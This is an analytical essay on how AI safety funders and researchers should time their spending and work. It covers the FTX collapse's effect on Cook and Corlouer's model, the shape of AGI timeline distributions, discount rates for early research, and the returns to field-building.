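The starting capital of $4 billion is a rough estimate. Cook and Corlouer added up the wealth of people connected with effective altruism in October 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had $17.0 billion, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had $8.2 billion, and other donors had about $7.1 billion, for a total of $32.3 billion. Cook and Corlouer assumed that roughly 15% of this was for AI risk, and rounded down.

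The model was published on 24 October. On 8 November, Bankman-Fried lost nearly 94% of his wealth after customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, as Ligon (2022) reported. FTX filed for bankruptcy three days later, and Bloomberg's *Bankman-Fried’s Assets Plummet From $16 Billion to Zero in Days* valued his remaining assets at zero. Less than three weeks after publication, 53% of the wealth on which the estimate was based was gone. If the share meant for AI risk stayed the same, the starting capital fell from $4 billion to about $1.9 billion.

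The published test of starting money shows roughly how this affected the funder's prospects. The U values are discounted, so they aren't plain probabilities of success.

| Starting money | U | Compared with $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 0.031 | 10% |
| $40 million | 0.044 | 14% |
| $400 million | 0.092 | 29% |
| $2 billion | 0.219 | 69% |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 100% |
| $4.4 billion | 0.332 | 105% |
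| $6 billion | 0.386 | 122% |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 211% |

Halving the money lowers U by 31%, even if the funder switches to the best schedule for her smaller budget. Keeping the full budget but spending a constant 4% a year lowers U by about 13% in the case with medium difficulty and a 2040 median. A bad schedule therefore does much less harm than losing a major donor. Even the smallest budget leaves some chance of success, because the movement already has a stock of research and influence.

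The loss also changes the schedule. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder with ten times the default capital should spend at a much higher rate than one with a tenth of it, because the poorer funder has to save before she can reach the steep part of the success curve, while the richer one can move towards it immediately. A funder who lost half her capital in November 2022 and kept spending the same percentage would have halved her budget, and under the model she should probably have cut it further.

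Bankman-Fried's fortune affected two of the model's inputs, starting money and growth rate. Cook based the 20% growth rate partly on the growth of the movement's wealth from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. Without Bankman-Fried, the 2022 figure is $15.3 billion, and growth since 2015 is only 6 or 7% a year. Correcting either input lowers the best spending rate. The published tests change starting money and growth separately, so they don't show the combined effect of a bankruptcy that changes both.

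Cook's uncertainty ranges held up better than his best guesses. He was 90% confident that the starting capital was between $1 billion and $15 billion, and that the growth rate was between 5% and 40%. The corrected figures fall inside both ranges, though the growth rate only just does. A funder who had looked for a schedule that worked across both full ranges would have been partly prepared for the collapse, even without considering that FTX might fail. But in the main model, money grows smoothly, with no sudden losses. The authors ran preliminary experiments with new donors arriving, and doubted that this would change the advice much. A version in which capital can shrink came out on 29 November, after the bankruptcy.

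The collapse also weakens the essay's headline comparison, that the movement was spending at most 3% of its capital a year and should spend at least 5%. Open Philanthropy's $80 million and the FTX Future Fund's $31 million come to 2.8% of $4 billion. Without the FTX grants and Bankman-Fried's share of the capital, the remaining $80 million is 4.2% of $1.9 billion, so the movement would appear closer to the recommended rate while giving less money. With medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the grid's recommended rate is still much higher than 4.2%, so the advice to spend faster probably still holds in that case. But the recommended amount would be much smaller even if the rate stayed the same, because 12% of the capital fell from $480 million a year before the collapse to about $230 million after it.

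## The shape of the AI timeline distribution

Cook and Corlouer label their three timelines by the median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Two funders can agree on the median and still disagree about how likely AGI is to arrive next year or to take a century. That disagreement can change their plans as much as a different median would.

### Two distributions with the same median

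Both of the spending models described so far use a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the median wait is m years and the spread is σ, the chance that AI arrives within t years is

F(t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take a median of ten years. With a spread of 0.5, there is about a two-in-three chance that AI arrives between 6 and 16 years from now. With a spread of 1.2, the same range is 3 to 33 years.

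The mode is the most likely date, and the tail covers very late dates. The hazard rate is the chance that AI arrives in the coming year if it hasn't arrived already. The last column of the table shows a distribution with the same ten-year median but a constant hazard rate.

| | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1.2 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 7.8 years | 2.4 years | now |
| Arrival within 1 year | almost 0% | 3% | 7% |
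| Arrival within 3 years | 1% | 16% | 19% |
| Arrival within 10 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| More than 20 years | 8% | 28% | 25% |
| Hazard rate in year 11 | 15% | 6% | 7% |

A project that produces results in three years keeps 99% of its value under the narrow log-normal and 84% under the wide one. A ten-year project keeps half its value under both, because ten years is the median of both distributions. To match the three-year project, the ten-year one has to do 2.0 times as much good under the narrow distribution and 1.7 times as much under the wide one. For a twenty-year project, the figures are 12 and 3. Greater uncertainty therefore makes very slow projects look much better, although people often give it as a reason to hurry.

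A funder who decides every year whether to keep her money needs to know the hazard rate. Ignoring diminishing returns, a dollar that earns 5% is worth holding for another year if the hazard rate is below 4.8%. The hazard rate stays below that level for the first four years under the narrow distribution, but only for the first year under the wide one. If ten years pass without AI, the median remaining wait is four years under the narrow distribution and twelve and a half under the wide one, which is longer than the wide distribution's median wait at the start.

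The tail matters most to people who can wait a long time. A dollar invested at 5% a year grows to about $130 in a century. The wide distribution gives a 2.7% chance that AI still hasn't arrived by then, so the expected amount available in time is $3.60. A funder who only wanted to maximise expected dollars would rather save for a century than spend now, despite a 97% chance of being too late. Diminishing returns and discounting make waiting less attractive, and the published models also leave out part of the tail. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* leaves out everything after two centuries. Cook and Corlouer look for the best schedule only up to 2100, although about 14% of their 2050-median timeline lies beyond that.

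### Fitting a curve to two points

Users of Cook and Corlouer's model enter two points on their AGI timeline, and the software fits a log-normal to them. For the 2030 column of the main grid, Cook and Corlouer entered a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2030. For the 2040 column they entered 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and for the 2050 column they entered 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2075. Counting from 2022, the fitted log-normals have spreads (σ) of about 0.70, 1.11 and 0.95. The columns therefore differ in spread as well as in median, and some of the difference between their spending rates may come from the spread. Moving from the first column to the second raises the median wait from 8 years to 18 but lowers the chance of AGI within three years only from 8% to 5%. In the third column that chance is 1%.

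The alternate model also has a 2030 column, but its inputs are a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2040. These give a spread of 1.2 and a 21% chance of AGI within three years, so the two models' results for "2030" are based on quite different timelines.

In the alternate model, a funder builds up a stock of people, skills and trust, and uses some of it each year for direct work. Only 37% of that work is still useful after two years, so it helps only if AGI comes soon after it. The recommended spending rate is 5 to 10% of the stock a year for the 2030 timeline and at most about 3% for the later ones. But a log-normal distribution starts at zero, so it puts little weight on the next few years. Cook and Corlouer point out that a distribution with more weight there would raise the initial spending rate, though the schedule would probably look similar after enough years.

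The effect is large in the first year. With a constant hazard rate and a median of 2040, the chance of AGI within a year of 2022 would have been 3.8%, compared with 0.5% under the fitted log-normal. The main model uses the same type of curve and presumably has the same bias, but the bias should matter less for its research spending because research in that model loses only 3% of its value a year.

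In 2022, it was reasonable to put the chance of AGI arriving in 2023 near zero. But the curve starts near zero whatever the starting date, so someone who refits it every January will always find a near-zero chance of AGI that year, even in the year it arrives.

Fitting a curve to a forecast can also raise the near-term probability. In October 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072. A log-normal curve through the first two points gives a 7% chance of AGI within three years, while one through the last two gives 12%. A log-normal is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so for the same median, a longer late tail also puts more probability in the earliest years. A belief about the 2070s therefore changes the probability of AGI by 2025, which makes little sense.

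One way around this is to mix two distributions. Cook combined a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and the Metaculus timeline, to which he gave a median of 2039. With all the weight on the short timeline, the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile are 2025, 2027 and 2030. With equal weight on each timeline, they are 2026, 2030 and 2041. Halving the weight on the short timeline therefore makes the 25th percentile one year later and the 75th percentile eleven years later. That may be partly why, in his model, moving from 40% to 60% confidence in a short timeline does little to improve the spending schedule.

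### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In a Forethought essay that he posted on the EA Forum in March 2026, Ord argues that almost everyone should have a broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree, most of them are unsure themselves, and nobody is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading defender of short timelines. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that this happens by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord converts this distribution into a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later. If someone planned only for the most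 likely term, there would be about a two-in-three chance that the AI arrived in a different one.

Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038, which was about twelve years away, and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. No log-normal fits all three numbers, because the median of a log-normal is the geometric mean of the interval's ends, which here is √(3 × 100), or about 17 years. A log-normal fitted to his median and the early end has a spread of 1.08 and reaches 90% after 48 years instead of 100. One fitted to the median and the late end has a spread of 1.65 and gives a 10% chance of arrival within about 17 months.

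The first curve is better for a project that takes a few years. It gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years, close to Ord's own estimate of one in five, while the second gives 30%. The second curve is better for a fund meant to last for generations.

Ord's book example relies on the one-in-five estimate. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and for some time afterwards he thought there was no time to write another. He now believes he overrated that argument. But a book keeps 80% of its value only if its whole benefit arrives at the five-year mark. If people read it and act on it evenly over the following ten years, it keeps about 58% under the first curve. That is a much bigger loss, but it still doesn't rule out a book that would do twice as much good as the alternative.

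Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. With the same curve, a ten-year project has to do 1.6 times as much good as a three-year one to make up for the greater risk of being late. Ord thinks people's best options are often several times better than their second best, and if he is right, a factor of 1.6 will often not change which option is best. But the 1.6 figure doesn't include the extra value of doing direct work while few others are doing it, which Ord says can matter more than the risk of being late.

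### Should people give short timelines extra weight?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented on the essay that he agreed with much of it but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thought that an hour of work does more good if timelines are short, and that work aimed at short timelines is more useful if they turn out to be long than work aimed at long timelines is if they turn out to be short.

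His numbers imply a log-normal spread of about 1.03, almost the same as Ord's near-term spread. The two forecasts have different medians and are partly about different events, since automated AI research could come well before AI that transforms the world.

A small model shows how much each of his premises matters. Let p be the chance that AI comes early. Work aimed at a late arrival does 1 unit of good if AI comes late, and work aimed at an early arrival does L units if it comes early. If AI comes at the other time, early-aimed work still does a units of good, and late-aimed work still does b × L units. Aiming early is better if

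L > ((1 − p) / p) × ((1 − a) / (1 − b))

| Chance of early arrival | No transfer | Early-aimed work transfers better (a = 0.5, b = 0.1) | Late-aimed work transfers better (a = 0.1, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

If "early" means within five years, Ord puts the chance of early AI at about 20% and Greenblatt puts it at 50%. If Greenblatt is right about the probability and about transfer, people should aim their work at the early case even if it would do only slightly more than half as much good there as late-aimed work would do in the late case. With Ord's probability, early-aimed work would have to do more than twice as much good, even under the transfer assumption that favours it. Their different timelines could therefore explain much of their disagreement about what to do, although Greenblatt lists leverage first.

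The best argument for high leverage is probably that early arrival is neglected. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues expected about ten times as much total work if AI came later, and with logarithmic returns that alone would give L = 10, more than any threshold in the table. But those estimates are from 2015, and Ord suspects that people who already work on AI safety are hedging strongly against an early arrival, and may even be betting on it. If he is right, the advantage has shrunk for them, but not for governments, which he thinks still give early arrival far too little attention.

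Greenblatt also argues that short timelines are riskier and that riskier worlds offer more leverage. If success follows an S-shaped curve like Cook and Corlouer's, the second claim is true only up to a point. On that curve, the benefit of a little more preparedness is proportional to Q(1 − Q), where Q is the chance of success. Raising the risk from 20% to 50% increases the benefit by 56%, but raising it further to 90% cuts it by almost two thirds, so a bit more research won't help much if an early arrival would almost certainly be a disaster.

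Forethought's research note on leverage ranks timelines differently for different people and kinds of work. Researchers who already know the field and can start at once probably have the most leverage over AI takeover at the short end of a range from two to ten years. Funders have more at the long end, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well without time to hire and train people. For work on making the future better if humans avoid a takeover, such as preventing coups, the note favours timelines of more than ten years, because a takeover is less likely in them and the work is therefore less likely to be wasted. Greenblatt calls a version of this argument the objection he finds most sympathetic, though he doesn't currently accept it. The note doesn't estimate how much risk anyone can remove in each timeline, so its rankings are judgements.

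Some of the note's examples support Greenblatt on transfer. Outreach to high-school students and backing a candidate for junior political office are both worth much less if AI research is automated by the end of 2027. But work aimed at short timelines can also do harm if AI comes late, in which case *a* is negative. Ord's example is American export controls on chips. He thinks the government designed them with short timelines in mind, and that by 2035 they may have pushed China into building a stronger chip industry of its own. A LessWrong commenter on the Forethought essay pointed to AI companies that justify pushing the technology forward by saying it is coming soon anyway. If *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.1, the threshold for *L* rises to 6.7 with Ord's probability and 1.7 with Greenblatt's. Nobody in the exchange offered data on either kind of transfer.

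Michael Dickens disagreed with Ord for a different reason. In an earlier essay, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), he criticised the habit of proposing a research agenda for every non-alignment existential problem that AI may bring, such as permanent mass unemployment. In a comment on Ord's essay, he wrote that this research assumes long timelines, and that he had seen almost no reports on how to solve these problems if AI came soon. He therefore doubted that the AI safety community is hedging well against an early arrival. He wanted relatively less effort on solving alignment and more on lengthening timelines.

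His objection changes the problem, because it means people partly choose the distribution. In the earlier example with a spread of 1.2, delaying every arrival date by a year raises the three-year project's value from 84% to 91% of its full amount. It does this for all such projects at once, which is a strong argument for delay if delay is feasible. Cook and Corlouer's model cannot represent delay. They expected funders to have too little influence over an early arrival for this omission to change their results much, but were less sure about later arrivals.

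Ord has since accepted part of Greenblatt's case. In a July interview with the podcast host Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he hadn't changed his median, but he agreed that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected. He rejected the advice that everyone should work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He would rather have people specialise in different horizons, so that the community as a whole covers the range. The small model supports this more than it may seem to, since L is the value of the next unit of work and falls as more people work for short timelines.

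### Forecasts of different events

The forecasts below are for different thresholds. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, represents the longer timelines in Ord's essay. The last two rows come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss in their report for the think tank RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

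| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | median 2030 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 50% within 5 years |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | median 2038 |
| Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | median 2045 |
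| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | median 2116 |

There is a 20% chance that the Forecasting Research Institute's event doesn't happen before 2100. Including that possibility, the chance that it happens by 2050 is about 40%, so the unconditional median is after 2050.

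In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for one event and 2116 for another, the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires technology that is capable enough and companies that actually deploy it. They add that different wordings of the same definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. With a spread of 1, a ten-year project loses 19% of its value if its deadline is the 2047 event, but only 1% if its deadline is the 2116 event.

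Pooling these forecasts without matching their definitions produces a distribution that is too wide. Suppose one expert has a median of five years and another a median of twenty, each with a spread of 0.5. Averaging their distributions gives an 8% chance of arrival within three years, compared with 1% for a single distribution with a median of ten and the same spread. The extra width is real uncertainty if the experts disagree about the facts, but if they are forecasting different events, the average isn't a forecast of either one.

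Definitions don't explain all the spread, though. The events in the first and sixth rows are quite similar, but the forecasts are decades apart. Ord also shows forecasts from 2023 in which Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra all answered the same question about remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, and each distribution was broad. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier.

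Ord's own threshold covers several events, such as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. A commenter on LessWrong thought these could come years apart and would need three separate distributions. Another replied that once AI has caused the unemployment and the doubling, it will probably be doing AI research at least a hundred times faster than people do. Ten years of human progress would then take about five weeks, and AI able to take over would follow within months. The first commenter then became less sure that there would be a long gap.

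Ord defended the vague threshold on the EA Forum by saying he wants to know the deadline for having an impact. A precise definition, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs, would need a further forecast of how that event relates to the deadline. He also told Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might need six months to twenty years of experience before it could do some senior jobs well. A researcher working on alignment probably has to finish before AI is capable of a takeover, while someone designing support for displaced workers may have until companies have learned to use AI. These two people need different distributions even if they agree about how fast the technology is moving.

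## How much to discount early research

A researcher who knows her timeline distribution still has to guess how much of this year's work will be useful when AI arrives. Modellers usually express this guess as a discount, the percentage of value that work loses for each year it is done before AI arrives. At least five different losses are called discounts, and not all of them are reasons to wait.

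### Five losses that are easy to merge

Suppose a researcher spends 2027 designing a test that catches AI systems deceiving their users, and transformative AI arrives in 2042. The test may be worth less than one she designed in 2037, for three reasons. The first is nearsightedness, because in 2027 she may not see that deception isn't the main danger, or that this kind of test would miss it. The second is depreciation, because the test could work well on the systems of 2027 but stop working when companies build them differently. The third is displacement, because another group might have produced the same test in 2032, in which case she only brought it forward by five years. All three are reasons to wait, since in 2037 she would understand the problem better, build for newer systems and know what other people had left undone.

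A nuclear war before 2042 would also make her test useless, whether she designed it in 2027 or 2037. Some people have a pure time preference, meaning that they care less about a benefit simply because it comes later, but the benefit of a safe arrival comes in 2042 either way. Modellers often add both factors to the discount on early work, though neither makes 2037 a better year to work than 2027. Both make late arrivals count for less relative to early ones, and only early work can help if AI arrives early. They therefore favour starting now, which is why a higher discount rate speeds up spending in Cook and Corlouer's model.

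Displacement can also favour haste. Ord counts it as a reason to wait, but a user who adds Ord's discount on early research to the discount rate in Cook and Corlouer's model will get the opposite advice, to spend sooner. This is because Ord has a different case in mind from Cook and Corlouer. If other people will do the piece of work a researcher would have done, she should wait and see which pieces remain, but if they will finish the whole job, money kept for later is wasted.

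### The published guesses on one scale

If a share k of the value is left after t years, the yearly rate of loss is −ln(k)/t.

| Guess | Value left | Years | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, specific research | under 10% | 30 | over 7.7% |
| Cook and Corlouer, language-model research | 1–30% | 28 | 4.3–16% |
| Cook and Corlouer, all safety research | 43% | 28 | 3% |
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, highest relevance ratio (3) | 33% | 35 | 3.1% |
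| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, median ratio (1.5) | 67% | 35 | 1.2% |
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, lowest ratio (0.5) | 200% | 35 | −2.0% |

Ord's rate would be 9.2% over 25 years and 6.6% over 35 years. The table uses the corrected 28 years for Cook and Corlouer. They are 90% sure that the rate for all safety research is between 1% and 20%. Cotton-Barratt gave no exact dates, so the table puts AI-soon 10 years away and AI-later 45 years away, the middle of each period.

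At Ord's rate of 7.7% a year, research loses half its value in nine years, compared with sixty years at 1.2%. Ord's rate would imply a relevance ratio of almost 15 over the same 35 years, but none of Cotton-Barratt's five colleagues gave a ratio above 3. One of them thought present work on AI-later was more relevant, perhaps because work on AI-soon has to bet on particular designs.

They were estimating different things, though. Ord's tenth combines nearsightedness, displacement and the lack of tools that people will build later. Suppose, for illustration, that early research has a 60% chance of addressing the right risk, a 50% chance of taking the right approach and a 60% chance of not duplicating later work, and that it achieves 55% of what later tools would allow. The product is about a tenth. But nearsightedness accounts for only the first two factors, which leave 30% of the value, or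 a loss of 4.0% a year. That is much closer to the highest estimate Cotton-Barratt received.

### When waiting beats working now

Let AI arrive in either 5 or 15 years, with probability P of the early date. The researcher can do a year's work now or put it off for ten years. Write δ for the yearly discount for distance from the deadline, and g for the yearly growth in what a year of research achieves. Working now is worth

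P·e^(−5δ) + (1 − P)·e^(−15δ)

Waiting is worth nothing if AI comes early. If AI comes late, she does more productive work five years before the deadline, so waiting is worth

(1 − P)·e^(10g)·e^(−5δ)

Waiting is therefore better if

e^(−10δ) < e^(10g) − P/(1 − P)

The table gives the smallest discount that satisfies this.

| Chance of the early date | No productivity growth | 2% growth a year | 5% growth a year |
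|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | waiting always wins | waiting always wins |
| 20% | 2.9% | 0.3% | waiting always wins |
| 30% | 5.6% | 2.3% | waiting always wins |
| 40% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| 50% | waiting never wins | 15.1% | 4.3% |
| 60% | waiting never wins | waiting never wins | 19.1% |

The break-even discount depends heavily on productivity growth, even before allowing for AI systems that make later research cheaper. At a 40% chance of early arrival, raising growth from zero to 5% cuts the discount from 11.0% to almost nothing.

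A researcher can also easily count the same growth twice. With a 40% chance of early arrival and no productivity growth, the break-even discount is 11.0%. Ord's 7.7% is below that, so she should work now. If she then adds 2% growth for better tools, the break-even falls to 5.9% and she would conclude that she should wait, but Ord's figure already includes better tools. She would also conclude that she should wait if she instead added 3% for results that go out of date and 2% for others getting there first, because the discount would rise to 12.7%. Ord's figure largely covers those losses too.

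The table also leaves out crowding. Suppose the same number of people work every year, starting from nothing, and returns are logarithmic. By year 15 they will have done three times as much work as by year 5, so a unit of work is worth three times as much if AI comes early. P/(1 − P) then becomes 3P/(1 − P). At a 20% chance of early arrival and no productivity growth, the break-even rises from 2.9% to 13.9%. So with Ord's current one-in-five chance of arrival within five years and his 2014 discount, waiting is better if crowding doesn't matter, and working now is better if it does.

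Waiting does not necessarily bring AI's arrival closer. If AI has the same chance h of arriving every year, then after ten years without AI it is still as far away, on average, as it was at the start. Working now is worth h/(h + δ), and working T years from now is worth e^((g−h)T) times as much. The discount cancels out, so waiting is better only if productivity grows faster than h, which is 7% for a ten-year median. Under the wide log-normal described earlier, the median remaining wait after ten years without AI would be longer than it was at the start. Nearsightedness is therefore a reason to wait only if AI's expected arrival gets closer as time passes, or if people learn about the problem in the meantime regardless of when AI will arrive.

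### How early safety research has aged

No one seems to have measured any of these rates directly for safety research. The closest evidence comes from researchers' later accounts of their own projects and from citation studies of neighbouring fields.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest example of early research that has kept its value. People compare an AI system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the system is trained to score well on the reward model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the method from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues on games and robotics, through a 2018 essay by Jan Leike and colleagues on reward models, to the training of language models. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists the 2017 paper among four that strongly shaped technical alignment,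 each with more than 1,000 citations. The 2017 paper has lost almost none of its value in nine years, but people picked it because it was influential, so it can't show how the average paper from 2017 aged.

Low depreciation doesn't mean that the work had to happen early. In the discussion of his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano thought someone else would probably have developed the method. The argument against the work's impact that he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working on later models, so "you could have just waited until people would do it anyway". He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to work on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but his estimate of the necessary size was off by about two orders of magnitude. His critic was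 less sure that others would have developed RLHF anyway, because the other teams that built RLHF systems had ties to the same people and so weren't independent evidence.

A widely used method can also do harm. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research, describes how RLHF and other work by safety-minded researchers went into ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into AI. Christiano estimated that holding back the ChatGPT release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while his critic estimated closer to 8 to 16 weeks. They also disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. If early safety work brings the deadline forward, its value can be negative, which no discount rate can represent.

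The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, judged its own work more harshly. According to MIRI (2024), it turned to an engineering-heavy research programme in 2017, and its leaders declared in December 2020 that the push had "largely failed". They meant that they no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, which is more a judgement about its prospects than a test of its results. In 2023 the institute put policy and communications ahead of research. A commenter objected that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, too few to conclude much from their lack of success. The institute's older work on the theory of rational agents may also prove useful, since *What just happened?* now expresses hope of using it to align systems built from neural networks.

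Research on individual neurons shows that an abandoned approach can become useful again. Early interpretability researchers tried to understand neural networks one neuron at a time. Many gave up because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-describe a model's activity as a set of simpler features. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as those features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

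The revival of neuron-level research may not go far. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each prediction but a much larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Still, someone estimating the value of neuron-level research a few years ago would probably have written off much of it too soon, and a steady yearly loss can't describe a value that falls and then recovers.

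Citation studies cover far more papers, but they measure attention. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 71,500 papers on language processing. Around 62% of the works they cited came from the previous five years, and around 17% were more than ten years old. If citations decline at a steady rate as papers age, these shares imply a decline of about 18 or 19% a year, close to the top of Cook and Corlouer's range. But a growing field would show the same pattern even if its papers never became obsolete, because most of them are recent. If output grew at about 19% a year and every paper had the same chance of being cited regardless of age, 61% of citations would go to papers from the last five years and 15% to papers over ten years old. The data fit any combination of growth and obsolescence that adds up to about 19% a year, so the yearly loss from obsolescence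 could be anywhere from zero to about 19%.

The trend over time is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined about 300,000 papers and found that the average age of references in AI subfields fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. They attribute this to these fields producing new knowledge faster. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) reports a much smaller fall of 12.8% for language processing from a peak in 2015, and a fall of 2.2% for other fields from a peak in 2019.

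Researchers also ignore older work that is still good. Gehrmann ran a small evaluation program from 2022 on a difficult translation test meant for reward models, which the test's creators had not tried. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o, though it did clearly worse on translations into English. Few people check whether older safety results hold up. In a sample of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found none that cited an independent replication of its central claim. The sample is small, but without replications even a good citation study could only show which results people remember.

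### Early work changes the discount

All the calculations so far treat the discount as a fact about the world that the researcher can look up or guess. But people understand a problem better in ten years partly because somebody has worked on it, so if everybody waits, their understanding may not improve much. This is one of the exceptions to Ord's advice to wait.

A small amount of learning can offset a large discount. Suppose a researcher's year of work now keeps only a tenth of its direct value, and other people will do 100 researcher-years of work later. If her year makes that later work 0.9% more useful on average, it adds the equivalent of 0.9 researcher-years, so her early year is worth as much as a later one. Christiano's mistake about model size is an example of what an early project can teach, although that lesson would presumably have been easier to learn once larger models existed.

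This argument supports a few pilot projects more strongly than a large early programme. If researchers learn half as much from each project as from the one before, the fourth adds only 0.11 researcher-years through learning, and is worth about a fifth of a later year in total. Cook and Corlouer left the effect out of their default inputs because they were unsure whether past research makes new research easier or harder on balance.

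Researchers can also draw the wrong lesson from early work. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had lost faith in studying individual neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field's best-known evidence against that approach "was misread", and that the trouble lay mostly in the design of one early image model and in weak tools for examining it. If he is right, researchers spent years working around a problem that was largely specific to the first network they studied closely.

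## The growth rate of the field and the case for field-building

If much of a researcher's work will be out of date when AI arrives, she might do better to recruit the people who will work on the problem later. The usual argument for this starts from the field's growth rate. At 25% a year, a field doubles about every three years. If that growth has gone on for long enough, about two thirds of all the work done before AI arrives will be done in the last five years (1 − 1.25⁻⁵ = 67%). Whether this means early researchers matter mostly as recruiters depends on what causes the growth.

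### Growth from recruiting and growth that happens anyway

Let N be the number of people in the field, a be the net rate at which members recruit new ones, and b be the number who join each year for other reasons, such as news about AI or a job offer from an AI company.

N′ = aN + b

An observer sees only the field's total growth rate, say 25% a year. If members' recruiting causes all of that growth, adding one researcher today gives the field 9.3 more researchers in ten years, and together they do 33 researcher-years of work over that time. If recruiting causes growth of 5% a year and outside arrivals make up the rest, the field has 1.6 more researchers, who do 12.6 researcher-years. If recruiting causes none of the growth, the extra researcher adds only her own ten years of work. The outside arrivals would have come without her, so they don't count toward her contribution.

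They do change what her contribution is worth, because of crowding. In the earlier choice between working now and waiting ten years, AI arrives in year 5 or year 15. With a constant workforce and logarithmic returns, a unit of work was worth three times as much if AI came early. With 25% growth it is worth 9.3 times as much, because the total work done by year 15 is so much larger. At a 20% chance of early arrival, waiting is now never better, whatever the discount on early research, even if researchers become 5% more productive every year. Fast independent growth is therefore a reason to do direct work now, while few people are doing it.

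### What a year of recruiting returns

To compare the two options, let h be the chance per year that AI arrives, G the growth rate of the whole field, and k the rate at which recruits multiply through their own recruiting, minus the rate at which they leave. Recruits start work after L years of training. With logarithmic returns and a constant h, one extra recruit is worth

e^(−(h + G)L) / (h + G − k)

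years of direct work done now. The rates are continuous, so 25% a year goes in as 0.223. G appears only in the sum h + G, so for a given k, faster growth of the field lowers the value of a recruit exactly as a higher chance of AI arriving each year would. If AI comes late, her recruits will have done many years of work, but so will everyone else.

The table assumes that recruits bring in just enough people to replace those who leave (k = 0). If a year of recruiting brings in one extra person, direct work is better when the growth rate is above the figure in the last row.

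| Growth of the field | 1 year's training, 10-year median | 3 years' training, 10-year median | 5 years' training, 10-year median | 3 years' training, 5-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.5 | 11.7 | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Break-even growth | 65% | 32% | 22% | 24% |

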